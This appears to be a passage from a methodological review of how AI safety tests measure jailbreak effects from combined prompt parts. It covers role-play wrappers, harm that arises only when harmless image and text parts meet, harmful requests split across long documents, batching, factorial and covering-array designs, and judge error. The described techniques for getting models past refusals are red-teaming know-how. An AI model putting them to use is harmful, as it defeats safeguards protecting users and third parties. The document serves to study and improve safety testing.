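| Mistral | 44.8 | 35.1 | 19.9 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek | 41.1 | 32.8 | 42.1 | 9.7 |

Averaged over the two sets of actions, the checkpoint framing raised sensitivity in every model, with increases ranging from 8.4 points for MiniMax to 29.3 for GLM. Limiting the choices did not have a consistent effect: on average, it raised sensitivity by 20.4 points for DeepSeek and lowered it by 6.3 for Gemma.

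The effect of limiting the choices also depended strongly on the framing. For Mistral, limiting the choices raised sensitivity by 9.7 points under the checkpoint framing but lowered it by 18.3 points under the ordinary framing, an interaction of 28 points. For DeepSeek, it raised sensitivity by 8.3 points under the checkpoint framing and by 32.4 points under the ordinary framing. So no single correction could convert checkpoint results into open-choice results for all models.

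The models took an alternative action in only about 0.5% of the responses where they could, so the alternatives had their effect mostly without being used. Differences in wording may explain part of that effect. With ordinary framing and two choices, the prompt described the proposed action as the only permitted one and told the model to stop if it would not take it. The open version had no such sentence. Some models may have read the sentence as encouragement to go ahead, and others as a reminder that they could stop. The checkpoint framing also combined several changes, including statements that no tool would run and that there would be no further turn. A tester would have to vary these changes separately to find out which made the models more sensitive.

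## Harm that appears only when parts are combined

In the role-play experiments, the request itself was harmful, and the wrapper changed how models responded to it. In other prompts, no single part is harmful. In the lock example, neither the question nor a remark that the neighbour is away is alarming alone, but together they may suggest a burglary.

### Why labels on the parts fail

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, give a simple example with a photograph of food and a request:

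| | "Describe this dish" | "How do I serve this dish?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Safe | Safe |
| Spoiled food | Safe | Unsafe |

A filter that labels each part separately would pass both the photograph of spoiled food and the question about serving. Blocking all such photographs would also block the harmless description, and blocking all questions about serving would also block the one about fresh food.

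Changing either part of the unsafe prompt removes all the harm. With unsafe scored as 1 and safe as 0, the interaction contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The harm therefore comes entirely from the parts' interaction, and a tester cannot divide it between them.

Deleting a part can also mislead a tester about the model. If the tester removes the photograph and the model then explains how to serve the dish, the answer is safe because the remaining request is harmless. The tester therefore has to give every combination its own label. *VLTest* (2026), a study of ordinary errors on images and text, suggests how often this matters. In 8.3% of its candidate inputs, the image change and the text change each left the correct answer the same, but together they changed it.

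Graded scores can work better than labels. Zhang and colleagues built 600 groups of four prompts like those in the table. A rule that uses only the image or only the text can rank the unsafe prompt first in at most half of the groups, because another prompt always gets the same score. Simple classifiers using the internal states of two small models ranked it first in 95.8% and 93.0% of groups. When the models processed the image and text separately, classifiers given both results ranked it first in 93.0% and 85.9%.

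If spoiled food and a request to serve food each get one point, only the unsafe prompt scores two, so adding up scores is enough to identify it. But addition fails when the same action is dangerous in one setting and protective in another. Opening a window is sensible when paint fumes fill the room and unwise when wildfire smoke fills the street, and the reverse is true of keeping it shut. Adding fixed scores for the settings and actions therefore cannot separate the safe combinations from the unsafe ones.

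In *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), people labelled the image, the text and their combination separately for 8,187 examples. Models classified about 90% of examples correctly when all three were unsafe, but only 20–55% when a safe image and safe text were unsafe together. In 34% of all errors on combinations, including harmless combinations labelled unsafe, the model had classified both the image and the text correctly.

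AI agents have a similar weakness. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that agents refused most harmful tasks when they were stated whole, but refused far fewer of the subtasks that made them up. Safety filters labelled about 97% of the subtasks benign.

A benchmark can contain unsafe combinations without testing whether a model understands them. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) examined MSSBench, which pairs each request with a safe and an unsafe scene. In its chat section, a rule that labeled every image longer than 640 pixels unsafe was right 82.3% of the time. Of the seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 88.4%. The rule works because the safe and unsafe photographs come from different sources. On 88 pairs matched for size, the rule's accuracy fell to 50%, while Opus 5.5 scored 92.0%.

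### One word and a railing

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SSU-Bench, which uses much smaller changes. In 57 pairs, one word of the request changes and the image stays the same. For example, one photograph shows a railing at the edge of a cliff, where it is safe to stand "behind" the railing but not "beyond" it. In another 60 pairs, the request stays the same and a small region of the image changes, such as a traffic light that turns red. Two annotators checked that every image and every request was harmless on its own.

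Three open-weight models judged whether each combination was safe. A pair counts as correct only if the model judged both versions correctly:

| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word pairs correct (of 57) | 43 | 39 | 28 |
| The same pairs without the image | 23 | 16 | 10 |
| Image pairs correct (of 60) | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Image pairs where the model saw the change | 51 | 48 | 48 |

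Random guessing would get about 14 of the 57 one-word pairs right, so the wording alone seems to help Qwen somewhat. For example, a question about standing "beyond" a railing may sound risky even without the cliff.

For the last row, the team asked a factual question about each image, such as whether the light was red. The models judged an unsafe image to be safe 78 times, but they answered the factual question correctly in 61 of those cases, so most of these failures did not come from misreading the image.

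The researchers then traced how the changed word or region affects the verdict. They copied the model's internal state at one position and layer from the safe version into its run on the unsafe version, and measured how far the verdict moved back towards safe:

recovery = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe)

P_safe and P_unsafe are the probabilities of a "safe" verdict for the two original versions, and P_patched is the probability for the unsafe version after the copying. A recovery of 0 means the copied state made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the safe verdict.

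In the one-word pairs, copying the state at the changed word restored the verdict almost completely in the early layers. In the middle layers, most of the effect came from the text after that word. The researchers call a point 54–70% of the way through the network the *handoff layer*. Copying the last token's state alone gave a recovery of 0.01–0.03 before this layer and 0.91–0.96 from it onward. Image changes reached the last token within one layer of the same point.

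The last token receives the information mostly through the text between it and the changed word. Blocking its attention to the changed word left at least 92% of the difference between the two verdicts, while blocking its attention to the text in between, around the handoff layer, left only 18–51%.

When a model detected a hazard but judged the image safe, most of the information about the hazard was lost between the image and the text after it. The model's internal state at the edited region shifted as much as in correctly judged pairs. In the following text, the shift was only 9–20% of its usual size for the safety question, but 75–85% for the factual question. With the role-play wrappers, models similarly distinguished harmful requests while processing them, but much less clearly where the answer began.

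Strengthening the attention from this text to selected parts of the image corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards and raised the number of correctly judged image pairs from 66 to 93 of 180 across the three models. Making the models more likely to answer "unsafe" gave at most 78 correct pairs, so the stronger attention also improved their judgement. The models gave only yes-or-no verdicts in these tests, and they might behave differently when answering a user's question.

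### Requests that a model has to infer

The parts can also be sentences scattered through a long document. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, took 100 harmful objectives from AdvBench and presented each in four forms:

- **Stated:** the whole request appears in the text.
- **Two pieces:** each piece supplies what the other lacks.
- **Three pieces:** each piece depends on the one before.
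- **Four pieces:** the model must also work out a connection that the text leaves unstated.

The prompts contained either no other text or enough unrelated material from books to reach about 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. All ended with the same neutral question. This gave 1,200 prompts, which the team ran on 15 models. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it fulfilled the harmful objective. The *Safety Ratio* is the share of answers that scored below 5:

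| Form | No other text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two pieces | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three pieces | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four pieces | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Without any other text, the average for divided requests was 44 points lower than for stated ones (95% interval 40 to 48). At both longer lengths, the gap was about 53 points (49 to 56). Most of the drop therefore comes from dividing the request, and a smaller part comes from document length.

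Length affected the models differently. Averaged over the three divided forms, the Safety Ratio of GPT-oss-120b fell from 91% with no other text to 40% at 64,000 tokens, while that of Qwen3-next-80b-thinking rose from 44% to 60%. The ratio counts more than refusals as safe. It also includes answers that fail to put the pieces together and answers that score 4, which the judge's scale gives to prohibited content that stops short of fully meeting the request. A rise therefore does not necessarily mean that a model became more careful.

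It's also unclear how much of the gap comes from the model having to infer the objective. The stated form requires the model to supply the harmful information itself, while the pieces in the divided forms already contain much of it, so the model may only have to organise it. A tester could separate the two effects by stating the objective openly alongside the same pieces and checking whether the model refuses more often.

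Some of the pieces are also not harmless on their own. A separate model checked the 300 sets of pieces and found that no single piece stated the whole request and that 295 sets preserved the original objective, but that 161 sets (53.7%) had at least one piece with some sign of danger. SSU-Bench is a cleaner example of harm that arises only from the combination.

The result does not seem to depend on which model wrote the pieces. Fu and colleagues had a second model write new pieces and tested them on GPT-oss-20b, the only target model in this comparison. The Safety Ratios changed by an average of 3.4 points, but the pattern remained. As the amount of other text increased from none to 64,000 tokens, the average ratio fell from 89.0% to 48.0% with the original pieces and from 85.7% to 51.0% with the new ones. Two models also showed a similar pattern on 100 requests from HarmBench.

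### Telling the failures apart

If a model gives a harmful answer to a combined prompt, it may have missed the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and helped anyway. If it gives a harmless answer, it may have refused, or it may have been unable to do the task. Different measurements can help to distinguish these cases:

| What went wrong | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The model could not do the task | Its accuracy on a harmless task with the same structure, or on a factual question about the same image |
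| The model did not infer the harm | Its verdict when asked whether the combination is safe, and its reasoning where available |
| The model inferred the harm but did not refuse | Whether it helps with the ordinary request despite recognising the harm |

To test whether a model could find and combine the pieces, Fu and colleagues divided harmless objectives in the same way. GPT-oss-20b evidently could, since it worked out 95–100% of them at every length. With four pieces and 64,000 tokens, it worked out all the harmless objectives, while its Safety Ratio on the harmful ones was 40%.

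*MSTS* (2025), a set of 400 unsafe prompts that combine images and text, provides another control by presenting the same content as text alone. Two models misunderstood the text-only versions less often and gave fewer unsafe answers to them, so some of their failures came from handling the image.

A model can work out the objective of a divided request without recognising that it is harmful. Fu and colleagues classified GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning on the divided requests at 16,000 tokens. With low reasoning effort, the model combined the pieces without recognising the harm in 72.7% of cases, and warned about the harm but still complied in 20.3%. With high effort, these shares fell to 13.0% and 10.0%, and the share of safe answers rose from 7% to 76%. Judging by the written reasoning, most failures at low effort were therefore failures to infer the harm. The 61 missed hazards in SSU-Bench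 look similar, in that a model may know the light is red without concluding that crossing is dangerous.

Barrios and Barrios found cases where a model judged the danger correctly but did not mention it to the user. In one example, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains and includes an image showing the view from the track. When asked about safety, LFM2.5-VL-3B gave a 70.4% probability that this scene was unsafe, compared with 1.8% for a view from above the rail yard. Its answer to the user's question explained shutter speeds and did not mention the track. Qwen3.5-2B also rated the track as riskier (26.9% against 8.5%), but both figures were below 50%, so it labelled both scenes safe.

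Each model rated the unsafe scene as riskier in at least 92% of 150 pairs. Yet Qwen's ordinary answers contained a warning for 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones, and LFM's contained one for about a quarter of each. These are small models, and choosing the riskier of two scenes is easier than judging one scene alone. Asking about safety also prompts a model to check for danger, so a correct rating does not prove that the model had detected the danger when it wrote its ordinary answer. *SameFact* found the same kind of gap between judging an action and choosing one.

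A model can fail to refuse even when the harmful request is explicit. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety in Batches?* that six models almost always refused harmful questions asked alone but often answered them when they were placed among benign ones.

Extra safety training can make models refuse more divided requests without making them better at recognising harm. Fu and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with two versions given such training. The average Safety Ratio on divided requests rose from 34.2% to 82.3% in one version and 55.0% in the other, but refusals of benign XSTest prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%, respectively. XSTest's prompts are single sentences, so these results don't measure how often the two versions would refuse a harmless objective divided into pieces. A tester could measure that by counting refusals, as well as correct answers, on the harmless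 divided tasks.

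## Building test prompts and choosing combinations

When harm can come from a combination of components, testers have to build the complete prompt and label it as a whole. Five optional components give 32 possible prompts for each request, so testers have to choose which combinations to run. They also need to record exactly what each prompt contained.

### What each test item should record

Take a harmful version of the lock question, in which a customer wants to get into a neighbour's house. One test item might look like this:

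| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base request | How to open the neighbour's front door without a key |
| Benign counterpart | How to open the customer's own front door without a key |
| System prompt | Present, wording 2: the retailer's instructions |
| Persona | Present, wording 2: a veteran locksmith |
| Scenario | Absent |
| User fact | Present, wording 2: the customer has used the shop before |
| Output instruction | Present, wording 2: five numbered steps |
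| Speaker and order | System message: system prompt. User message: persona, user fact, request, output instruction |
| Expected answer | Harmful version: decline. Benign version: give the steps |

The benign counterpart appears in the same combinations as the harmful request. Each wording number refers to a stored text, because the label "a persona" alone could describe anything from four words to a page.

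Five components can appear in 120 orders, too many to test alongside everything else. A tester can either fix one order, which limits the results to that order, or shuffle the components and record each order used.

The record should show the speaker role the model actually received, which can differ from the plan. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) gave four models a persona in the system message, but put it in the user's message for the fifth, o3-mini, which did not accept system messages. It also helps to record the source of each text and every change made to it, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) does in an example benchmark on teenagers' mental health.

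### Checking a composed prompt

Software can assemble thousands of prompts from such records, and some of them will be defective. Each prompt should pass four checks:

1. The request still asks for the same thing.
2. Every component marked as present is there, and no others are.
3. The text makes sense as a whole.
4. The expected answer is still right.

If the software inserts the request unchanged, a simple text comparison is enough for the first check. If a language model rewrites the request to fit its surroundings, a person or an independent model has to compare the two versions. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested how well models answer questions about images when the image is degraded, the question contains typing errors, or both. To reduce the risk of changing a question's meaning, the software never altered negations, quantities, directions or words shorter than four letters. Two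 annotators then read 300 altered questions and found the meaning intact in all of them.

Their study also shows why the second check is needed. Some random edits changed nothing, for example because the software selected no word in a short question. Only 384,069 of the 661,500 inputs planned for each model were distinct.

The third check catches components that contradict each other. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) tested 15 components of prompts for school mathematics. One requires concise reasoning and another requires the model to write out every calculation, so a prompt with both gives the model no clear instruction. Software testers handle such conflicts by listing *constraints*, rules that exclude invalid combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one constraint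 on a computer system's settings excludes 2 of 36 combinations.

Excluding combinations complicates the analysis, because if two components never appear together, the presence of one predicts the absence of the other. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), a paper on survey experiments, warns that the coefficients of a simple regression may then differ from the components' average effects. The tester can add terms for the restricted components to the regression, or reword the components so that they can appear together.

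For the last check, someone has to read the assembled prompt and decide what a good answer would be, because a fact about the user or a combination of harmless parts can change the right response.

### Five components, 32 combinations

Suppose the lock example's system prompt, persona, scenario, user fact and output instruction can each be present or absent. That gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, including the plain request. With 200 requests, three wordings and five sampled answers per prompt, each combination requires 200 × 3 × 5 = 3,000 answers, and all 32 require 96,000. Including the benign counterparts doubles the total.

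Each of the three wordings here is a complete set of component texts. If the wording were instead chosen separately for each component, each of the five components would have four options (absent or one of three wordings), giving 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

The main designs differ greatly in cost and in what they can measure:

| Design | Combinations | Answers | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
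| One at a time | 6 | 18,000 | Each component's effect on the plain request |
| Covering array for pairs | 6 | 18,000 | Whether failures appear when every pair of settings is tested |
| Covering array for triples | 10 | 30,000 | The same for every set of three settings |
| Half-fraction | 16 | 48,000 | Main effects and two-way interactions, if larger interactions are negligible |
| Full factorial | 32 | 96,000 | All main effects and interactions |

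Wan and Wang's results show how many failures can be missed by testing one change at a time. They used five kinds of image damage and five kinds of typing error, each at four strengths, for 40 tests with a single change and 400 that combined image damage with a typing error. Two Qwen models failed at least one of the 400 combined tests on 26–29% of the questions they had answered correctly in all 40 single-change tests.

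A question has many chances to fail in 400 tests, and fewer than 0.6% of the individual joint tests on these questions failed. But the failures were mostly not random. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests, about 90% failed again, while 0.3–0.6% of matched tests that had originally passed failed when repeated. These were errors of accuracy, not safety.

### What remains after subtracting the separate effects

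A full factorial design provides enough data to separate interactions, but the analysis can still mix them up. Jadhav and colleagues tested three output formats (free-form, JSON and XML), three personas and three levels of urgency, in all 27 combinations. Five OpenAI models each attempted 164 programming problems once per combination.

For each prompt with a format, a persona and an urgency message, the researchers calculated:

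I = Y(all three) − [Y(none) + Δ(format) + Δ(persona) + Δ(urgency)]

Y is the success rate, and each Δ is the change when the prompt contains only that component. They call I the "three-way interaction", but it is everything left after subtracting the separate effects. It therefore includes the three two-way interactions as well as the three-way one. The three-way interaction alone, for components A, B and C, is:

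Y(ABC) − Y(AB) − Y(AC) − Y(BC) + Y(A) + Y(B) + Y(C) − Y(none)

The difference can be large enough to reverse the sign. Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play results, averaged over three models, break down as follows:

| Part of the harmful compliance rate | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 13.9 |
| Separate effects of persona, scenario and closing instructions | +21.7 |
| Persona–scenario interaction | +27.4 |
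| Persona–closing interaction | +20.7 |
| Scenario–closing interaction | +34.0 |
| Three-way interaction | −37.5 |
| Complete wrapper | 80.2 |

The three-way interaction is −37.5 points. Each pair of parts already raises compliance so much that adding the two-way interactions to the plain rate and the separate effects would predict an impossible rate of 117.7%. Subtracting only the plain rate and the separate effects leaves +44.6 points, which looks like strong three-way reinforcement but still includes the two-way interactions.

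In the coding study, the most negative residual was −12.2 points, for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency. Jadhav and colleagues equate this with about 20 additional failures in 164 problems, relative to the additive prediction that the model would solve 85.4%. The model solved 73.2% of the problems with this prompt and 73.8% with the plain one, a difference of one problem. The residual therefore mostly reflects a predicted improvement that did not occur.

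All eight residuals for GPT-4o-mini were negative, but they are not independent. The formula for each residual includes the plain prompt's success rate twice, so if that rate is 1 point too low by chance, all eight residuals fall by 2 points. Longer prompts could also explain the negative residuals, and a tester could check this with neutral replacements of the same length.

The residuals are still a useful test of whether effects are additive. They averaged −7.6 and −4.2 points in the two GPT-4o models and between +1 and +2 points in the two GPT-4.1 models. Despite these problems, the results suggest that models differ in how they handle combined instructions.

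### What a half-fraction mixes together

A *fractional factorial* runs a balanced subset of the possible combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used a half-fraction to test five changes to the design and training of small language models. Out of 32 possible combinations, it ran the 16 with an odd number of changes: five with one change, ten with three, and one with all five.

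With five prompt components, the same choice would include the complete prompt but leave out the plain request, and the other half, with zero, two or four components, would do the reverse. A tester who wants both has to add a seventeenth combination.

The saving comes at the cost of *aliasing*, which means that the design cannot distinguish certain effects. Write D for the system prompt, P for the persona, S for the scenario, U for the user fact and O for the output instruction, and let each be +1 when present and −1 when absent. In every combination with an odd number of components:

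D × P × S × U × O = +1, and therefore P × S = D × U × O

The persona–scenario interaction and the three-way interaction of the other components have the same column of numbers, so their estimates are mixed together. Each main effect is mixed with a four-way interaction in the same way.

Suppose harmful compliance is 50% when the system prompt, user fact and output instruction are all present and 10% otherwise, regardless of the persona and scenario. In the half-fraction, those three components appear together only twice, once with both the persona and the scenario and once with neither. The average rate is therefore 20% with both, 20% with neither, and 10% with only one of them. This gives a persona-scenario interaction contrast of 20 − 10 − 10 + 20 = 20 points, even though the true interaction is zero.

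When a test design mixes several effects into one estimate, more samples make that estimate more precise but don't separate the effects. Sengupta ran every combination twice and got similar results for most of the larger effects, but stresses that repetition cannot solve this problem. An estimate can also be small because two large effects of opposite sign nearly cancel.

Statisticians often accept aliasing because they expect interactions among three or more factors to be small. The −37.5-point result in the role-play experiment is a good reason not to assume this for jailbreaks.

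A half-fraction makes the most sense when each combination takes a lot of work to set up, as when Sengupta had to train a new model for each one. With prompts, collecting the answers is usually most of the work. Testing all 32 combinations with two samples per prompt would take 38,400 answers, fewer than the 48,000 for a half-fraction with five samples per prompt. The tester loses some precision for each prompt but can separate all the effects.

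Testers can also choose the components of each prompt at random. In *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025) proved that, when the tester has no earlier data, including each component with probability one half is close to optimal for estimating interactions among up to a chosen number of components. With 48,000 prompts composed this way and one answer to each, each of the 32 combinations would receive about 1,500 answers.

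### Six combinations that cover every pair

A *covering array* for pairs contains every possible setting of every two components at least once. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the minimum for five on/off components as six combinations. One of their constructions starts with a row in which everything is absent, which is convenient here because that row is the plain request:

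| Prompt | System prompt | Persona | Scenario | User fact | Output instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In any two columns, all four settings appear: both present, both absent, and each one without the other.

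This set of six prompts is efficient for finding failures but poor for explaining them. If prompts 4 and 5 fail, the cause could be the persona and scenario together, the persona without the output instruction, or the scenario without the output instruction, because all three combinations occur in exactly those two prompts. More generally, six failure rates cannot determine 16 unknowns (the plain rate, five main effects and ten two-way interactions).

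The array also never combines the persona, scenario and output instruction, which together come closest to the complete role-play wrapper. Other arrays of the same size may include this combination. A six-row example in Ministry of Testing's *Software testers unite* has a row with four components but no plain request. Covering every set of three components takes at least ten combinations. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes ready-made arrays for larger problems.

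Covering arrays come from software testing, where a fault often occurs every time a particular combination of settings is used. A NIST tutorial (2019) contrasts this pass-or-fail result with classical experiments, where interactions raise or lower a continuous measurement. Safety tests have features of both, because each answer passes or fails but the result for a combination is a failure rate. A rise in that rate from 2% to 6% matters even if the model already fails sometimes on the plain request.

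According to fault reports that Qin and colleagues cite, testing all pairs could detect over 70% of faults in several software projects, and testing all triples about 90%. Pairwise testing did less well in Wan and Wang's image tests, which varied four factors: the kind and strength of image damage, and the kind and strength of typing error. For the Qwen models, pairwise arrays of 25 tests found only 53–57% of the questions that failed in at least one of the 400 combinations. Running the strongest changes first found 65–68% with the same number of tests, and an order based on other models' failures found about 80%.

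Testing only the strongest versions also misses failures. Of the questions that passed the single tests and all 25 maximum-strength combinations, 11–14% failed at some other combination. In one example, slight blur and mild typing errors together changed a correct answer, although all the maximum-strength combinations passed. Recording a prompt component only as present or absent may hide similar differences between its mild and elaborate versions.

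*Locating arrays* add enough tests to identify the cause of a failure, because each possible set of faulty interactions, up to a chosen number, produces a different pattern of failed tests. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) describes an algorithm that builds these arrays and can add redundant tests for systems that behave inconsistently. With only five components, a full factorial is simpler and also measures the size of each effect.

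### Limiting the number of components in a prompt

Fifteen components can form 32,768 combinations, many of which would be overloaded with instructions. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng therefore allowed exactly three components per prompt, which leaves 455 combinations, and tested sets of 21. They kept the order of components fixed, gave Llama-3.1-8B the same 200 school mathematics problems with each prompt, and measured accuracy rather than safety.

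The researchers compared several ways of choosing the 21 prompts. Their own method tries to use each component equally often (four or five times here) and to make every pair of components appear together about equally often. They use a small pilot test to tune the balance between these two aims.

All three tuned designs identified two instructions as harmful, one to set up equations and one to organise the information in a table. Two of the designs also identified step-by-step reasoning and solving each part separately as helpful.

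To check the results, the researchers built two prompts for each design, one with the three components that ranked best under that design and one with the three that ranked worst, and tested both on new problems. The model scored about 83% with no added components. The worst-ranked components lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points for eight of the nine designs. The best-ranked ones raised it by at most 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

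The results are good evidence that the method can find harmful instructions, although choosing the 21 prompts at random also found them. The evidence for the helpful components is weak, as is the evidence that tuned designs work better than simpler ones. The paper states that each tuned design found three or four components supported by both of its statistical analyses, but its results list three, four and zero, and the design with zero produced the 1.8-point gain.

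The design also cannot measure interactions between components. If two components interact, the analysis attributes the result to their separate effects. Each prompt contains three pairs, so 21 prompts can cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs, leaving at least 42 untested. Covering every pair would take at least 35 prompts of this size.

Fixing the number of components in each prompt also changes what the estimates mean. A tester cannot add a component without removing another, so the estimates compare components with one another and sum to zero when each appears equally often. Suppose three components raise harmful compliance by 2, 5 and 8 points, and each prompt contains exactly one. The estimates would be −3, 0 and +3, and the first component would look protective although it makes the model less safe. A safety test with this design should therefore include the plain request and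 each component alone, as Xie, Lekivetz and Deng did in their pilot.

### Coverage inside the model

Covering arrays count combinations in the prompt. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, instead measure how widely a set of prompts activates safety-related features inside the model:

1. They record the model's internal states for 100 harmful prompts.
2. They find 64 directions that capture most of the variation among those states.
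3. They measure how strongly each test prompt activates each direction.
4. They calculate six coverage scores. One is the share of directions that at least one prompt activates strongly, and another is the share of the 2,016 pairs of directions that some prompt activates together.

The method can detect some uninformative tests. When the researchers added harmless prompts, which don't test refusals, to a set of SORRY-Bench requests, the average of their six scores rose by only 0.76%, while older measures that count active neurons rose by 21.56%. Adding successful jailbreaks to a different benchmark raised the new scores by 17.89% and the older ones by 12.89%.

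These scores are less useful for choosing prompt components. A direction inside the model need not correspond to a persona, a scenario or any other part of the prompt, so a test set can cover every pair of directions and still miss some pairs of components. The directions the method finds also depend on the choice of the 100 harmful prompts.

A score can also reach its maximum too early. In Qwen2.5-7B, the plain requests alone activated about 99% of the directions and nearly all of the pairs, so better tests could hardly raise those two scores. The main experiments used three models of about 7 billion parameters, including the old Vicuna and Llama 2. The method also requires access to a model's internal states.

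*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) applies a related idea to tests of generated code, using a model's attention to estimate which requirements in a prompt the tests cover. Guiding test generation with this estimate found over 30% more faults than guiding it with ordinary code coverage. High coverage does not show how the components interact, a criticism *TestifAI* (2026) also makes of combinatorial testing for other deep-learning systems.

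### From artificial combinations to real prompts

A factorial experiment usually gives every combination of components the same weight, but some combinations are more common than others in the prompts people write. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, by de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, examines this problem in surveys that ask people to choose between invented profiles, such as political candidates. When components interact, the average effect of one depends on how often the others appear.

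In the earlier invented example, adding a persona raised the failure rate by 3 points without a scenario and by 34 points with one. The average effect is 18.5 points if the two cases are weighted equally. If only 5% of real prompts contained a scenario, the same measurements would give an average of 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 34, or about 4.6 points.

The weighting can change the conclusion as well as the size of an effect. In a study of US congressional candidates, being a woman had almost no average effect on votes when all profiles were equally likely. When de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the profiles to resemble actual members of Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones.

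One proposal is to either include test profiles at realistic frequencies or reweight the results afterwards. Reweighting lets a tester use the same answers for several groups of users. If the experiment covered all 32 combinations, the tester can reweight the measured rates directly. If it left some out, their rates have to come from a statistical model that includes the important interactions.

Collections of real conversations can be used to estimate how often each prompt component occurs. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found 14,727 questions about security and privacy in a collection of 3.2 million conversations. In a sample of 171 of these questions, only 10 depended on the surrounding conversation, so earlier messages may need little weight in tests on this topic. But the study excluded conversations flagged as toxic and prompts longer than 7,000 characters, and many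 of the longest prompts were jailbreak attempts. Its data are therefore weak evidence of how often attackers use each component.

Prompts can be unrealistic even when their components appear at realistic frequencies. Kempermann and colleagues based their questions on 2,700 Reddit posts, but a language model wrote the final versions and two researchers selected them. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) found that surveys with many varied attributes can exaggerate effects or reverse their direction compared with real decisions. That evidence concerns people, whose attention may shift when a survey lists many attributes. For language models, a tester could compare the assembled prompts with real ones that contain the same components.

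The right weights also depend on the purpose of the test. To estimate how many ordinary users will receive unsafe answers, a tester needs to know how often users typically write each combination. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* combines its failure rates with usage estimates to calculate that ChatGPT responds inadequately in about 100,000 interactions with US teenagers about self-injury. Attackers can try many combinations and keep the one that works, so in a test of resistance to attacks, the highest failure rate among the combinations matters more than any average, even if ordinary users almost never write such a prompt.

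## Judge error and statistical reliability

Even with perfectly matched prompts, a difference between two failure rates can come from the judge's mistakes, from the particular texts in the test, or from chance.

### How a judge can invent an effect

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are harmful with or without a role-play wrapper, so the wrapper has no effect. The judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in both conditions. It wrongly flags 2% of the safe plain answers but 12% of the safe role-play answers, perhaps because a character's dramatic tone sounds dangerous. For every 1,000 answers in each condition, the judge reports:

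| | Plain request | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged (of 100) | 90 | 90 |
| Safe answers flagged (of 900) | 18 | 108 |
| Measured failure rate | 10.8% | 19.8% |

The role-play wrapper seems to add 9 percentage points to the failure rate, but more than half of the role-play answers marked as failures are safe. A larger test would only make this false result look more certain. With 3,000 independent answers per condition, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 7 to 11 points.

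Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of safe answers that it flags. In their example, two systems both fail 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harmful answers from the first system and flags more safe answers from the second. Equal judge accuracy in two conditions is therefore not enough for a fair comparison.

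If the judge's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) stay the same across conditions, its errors cannot create an effect, but they multiply real ones by TPR − FPR. With a judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and flags 12% of safe ones, a true 10-point effect would appear as 7.8 points. Errors that occur mainly when a persona and a scenario appear together can create a false interaction between them.

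### Errors that depend on the prompt

*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven judges on answers to Chinese safety questions and found errors much like those in the invented example. One judge, PolyGuard, flagged nearly all the safe answers to several role-based jailbreak templates as unsafe. Most judges were also better at catching unsafe answers to role-based templates than to some other kinds of prompt. Both tendencies raise the measured failure rate for role-play. But all seven judges missed many more unsafe answers when the prompt asked for an acrostic.

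An answer's style can change a judge's verdict even when the content stays the same. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers as stories. Three judges then missed 12 to 24 percentage points more of the unsafe answers, and a fourth flagged 6 points more of the safe ones. Rewriting the answers as bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. A scenario may well lead a model to tell a story, and an output instruction may lead it to write a list, so these errors could distort a comparison between the two prompt components. *Style Over Substance* (2026) found that adding one sentence to an answer changed 8–20% of verdicts for some judges but none for one widely deployed judge. It recommends restyling the answers in a test and reporting how many verdicts change.

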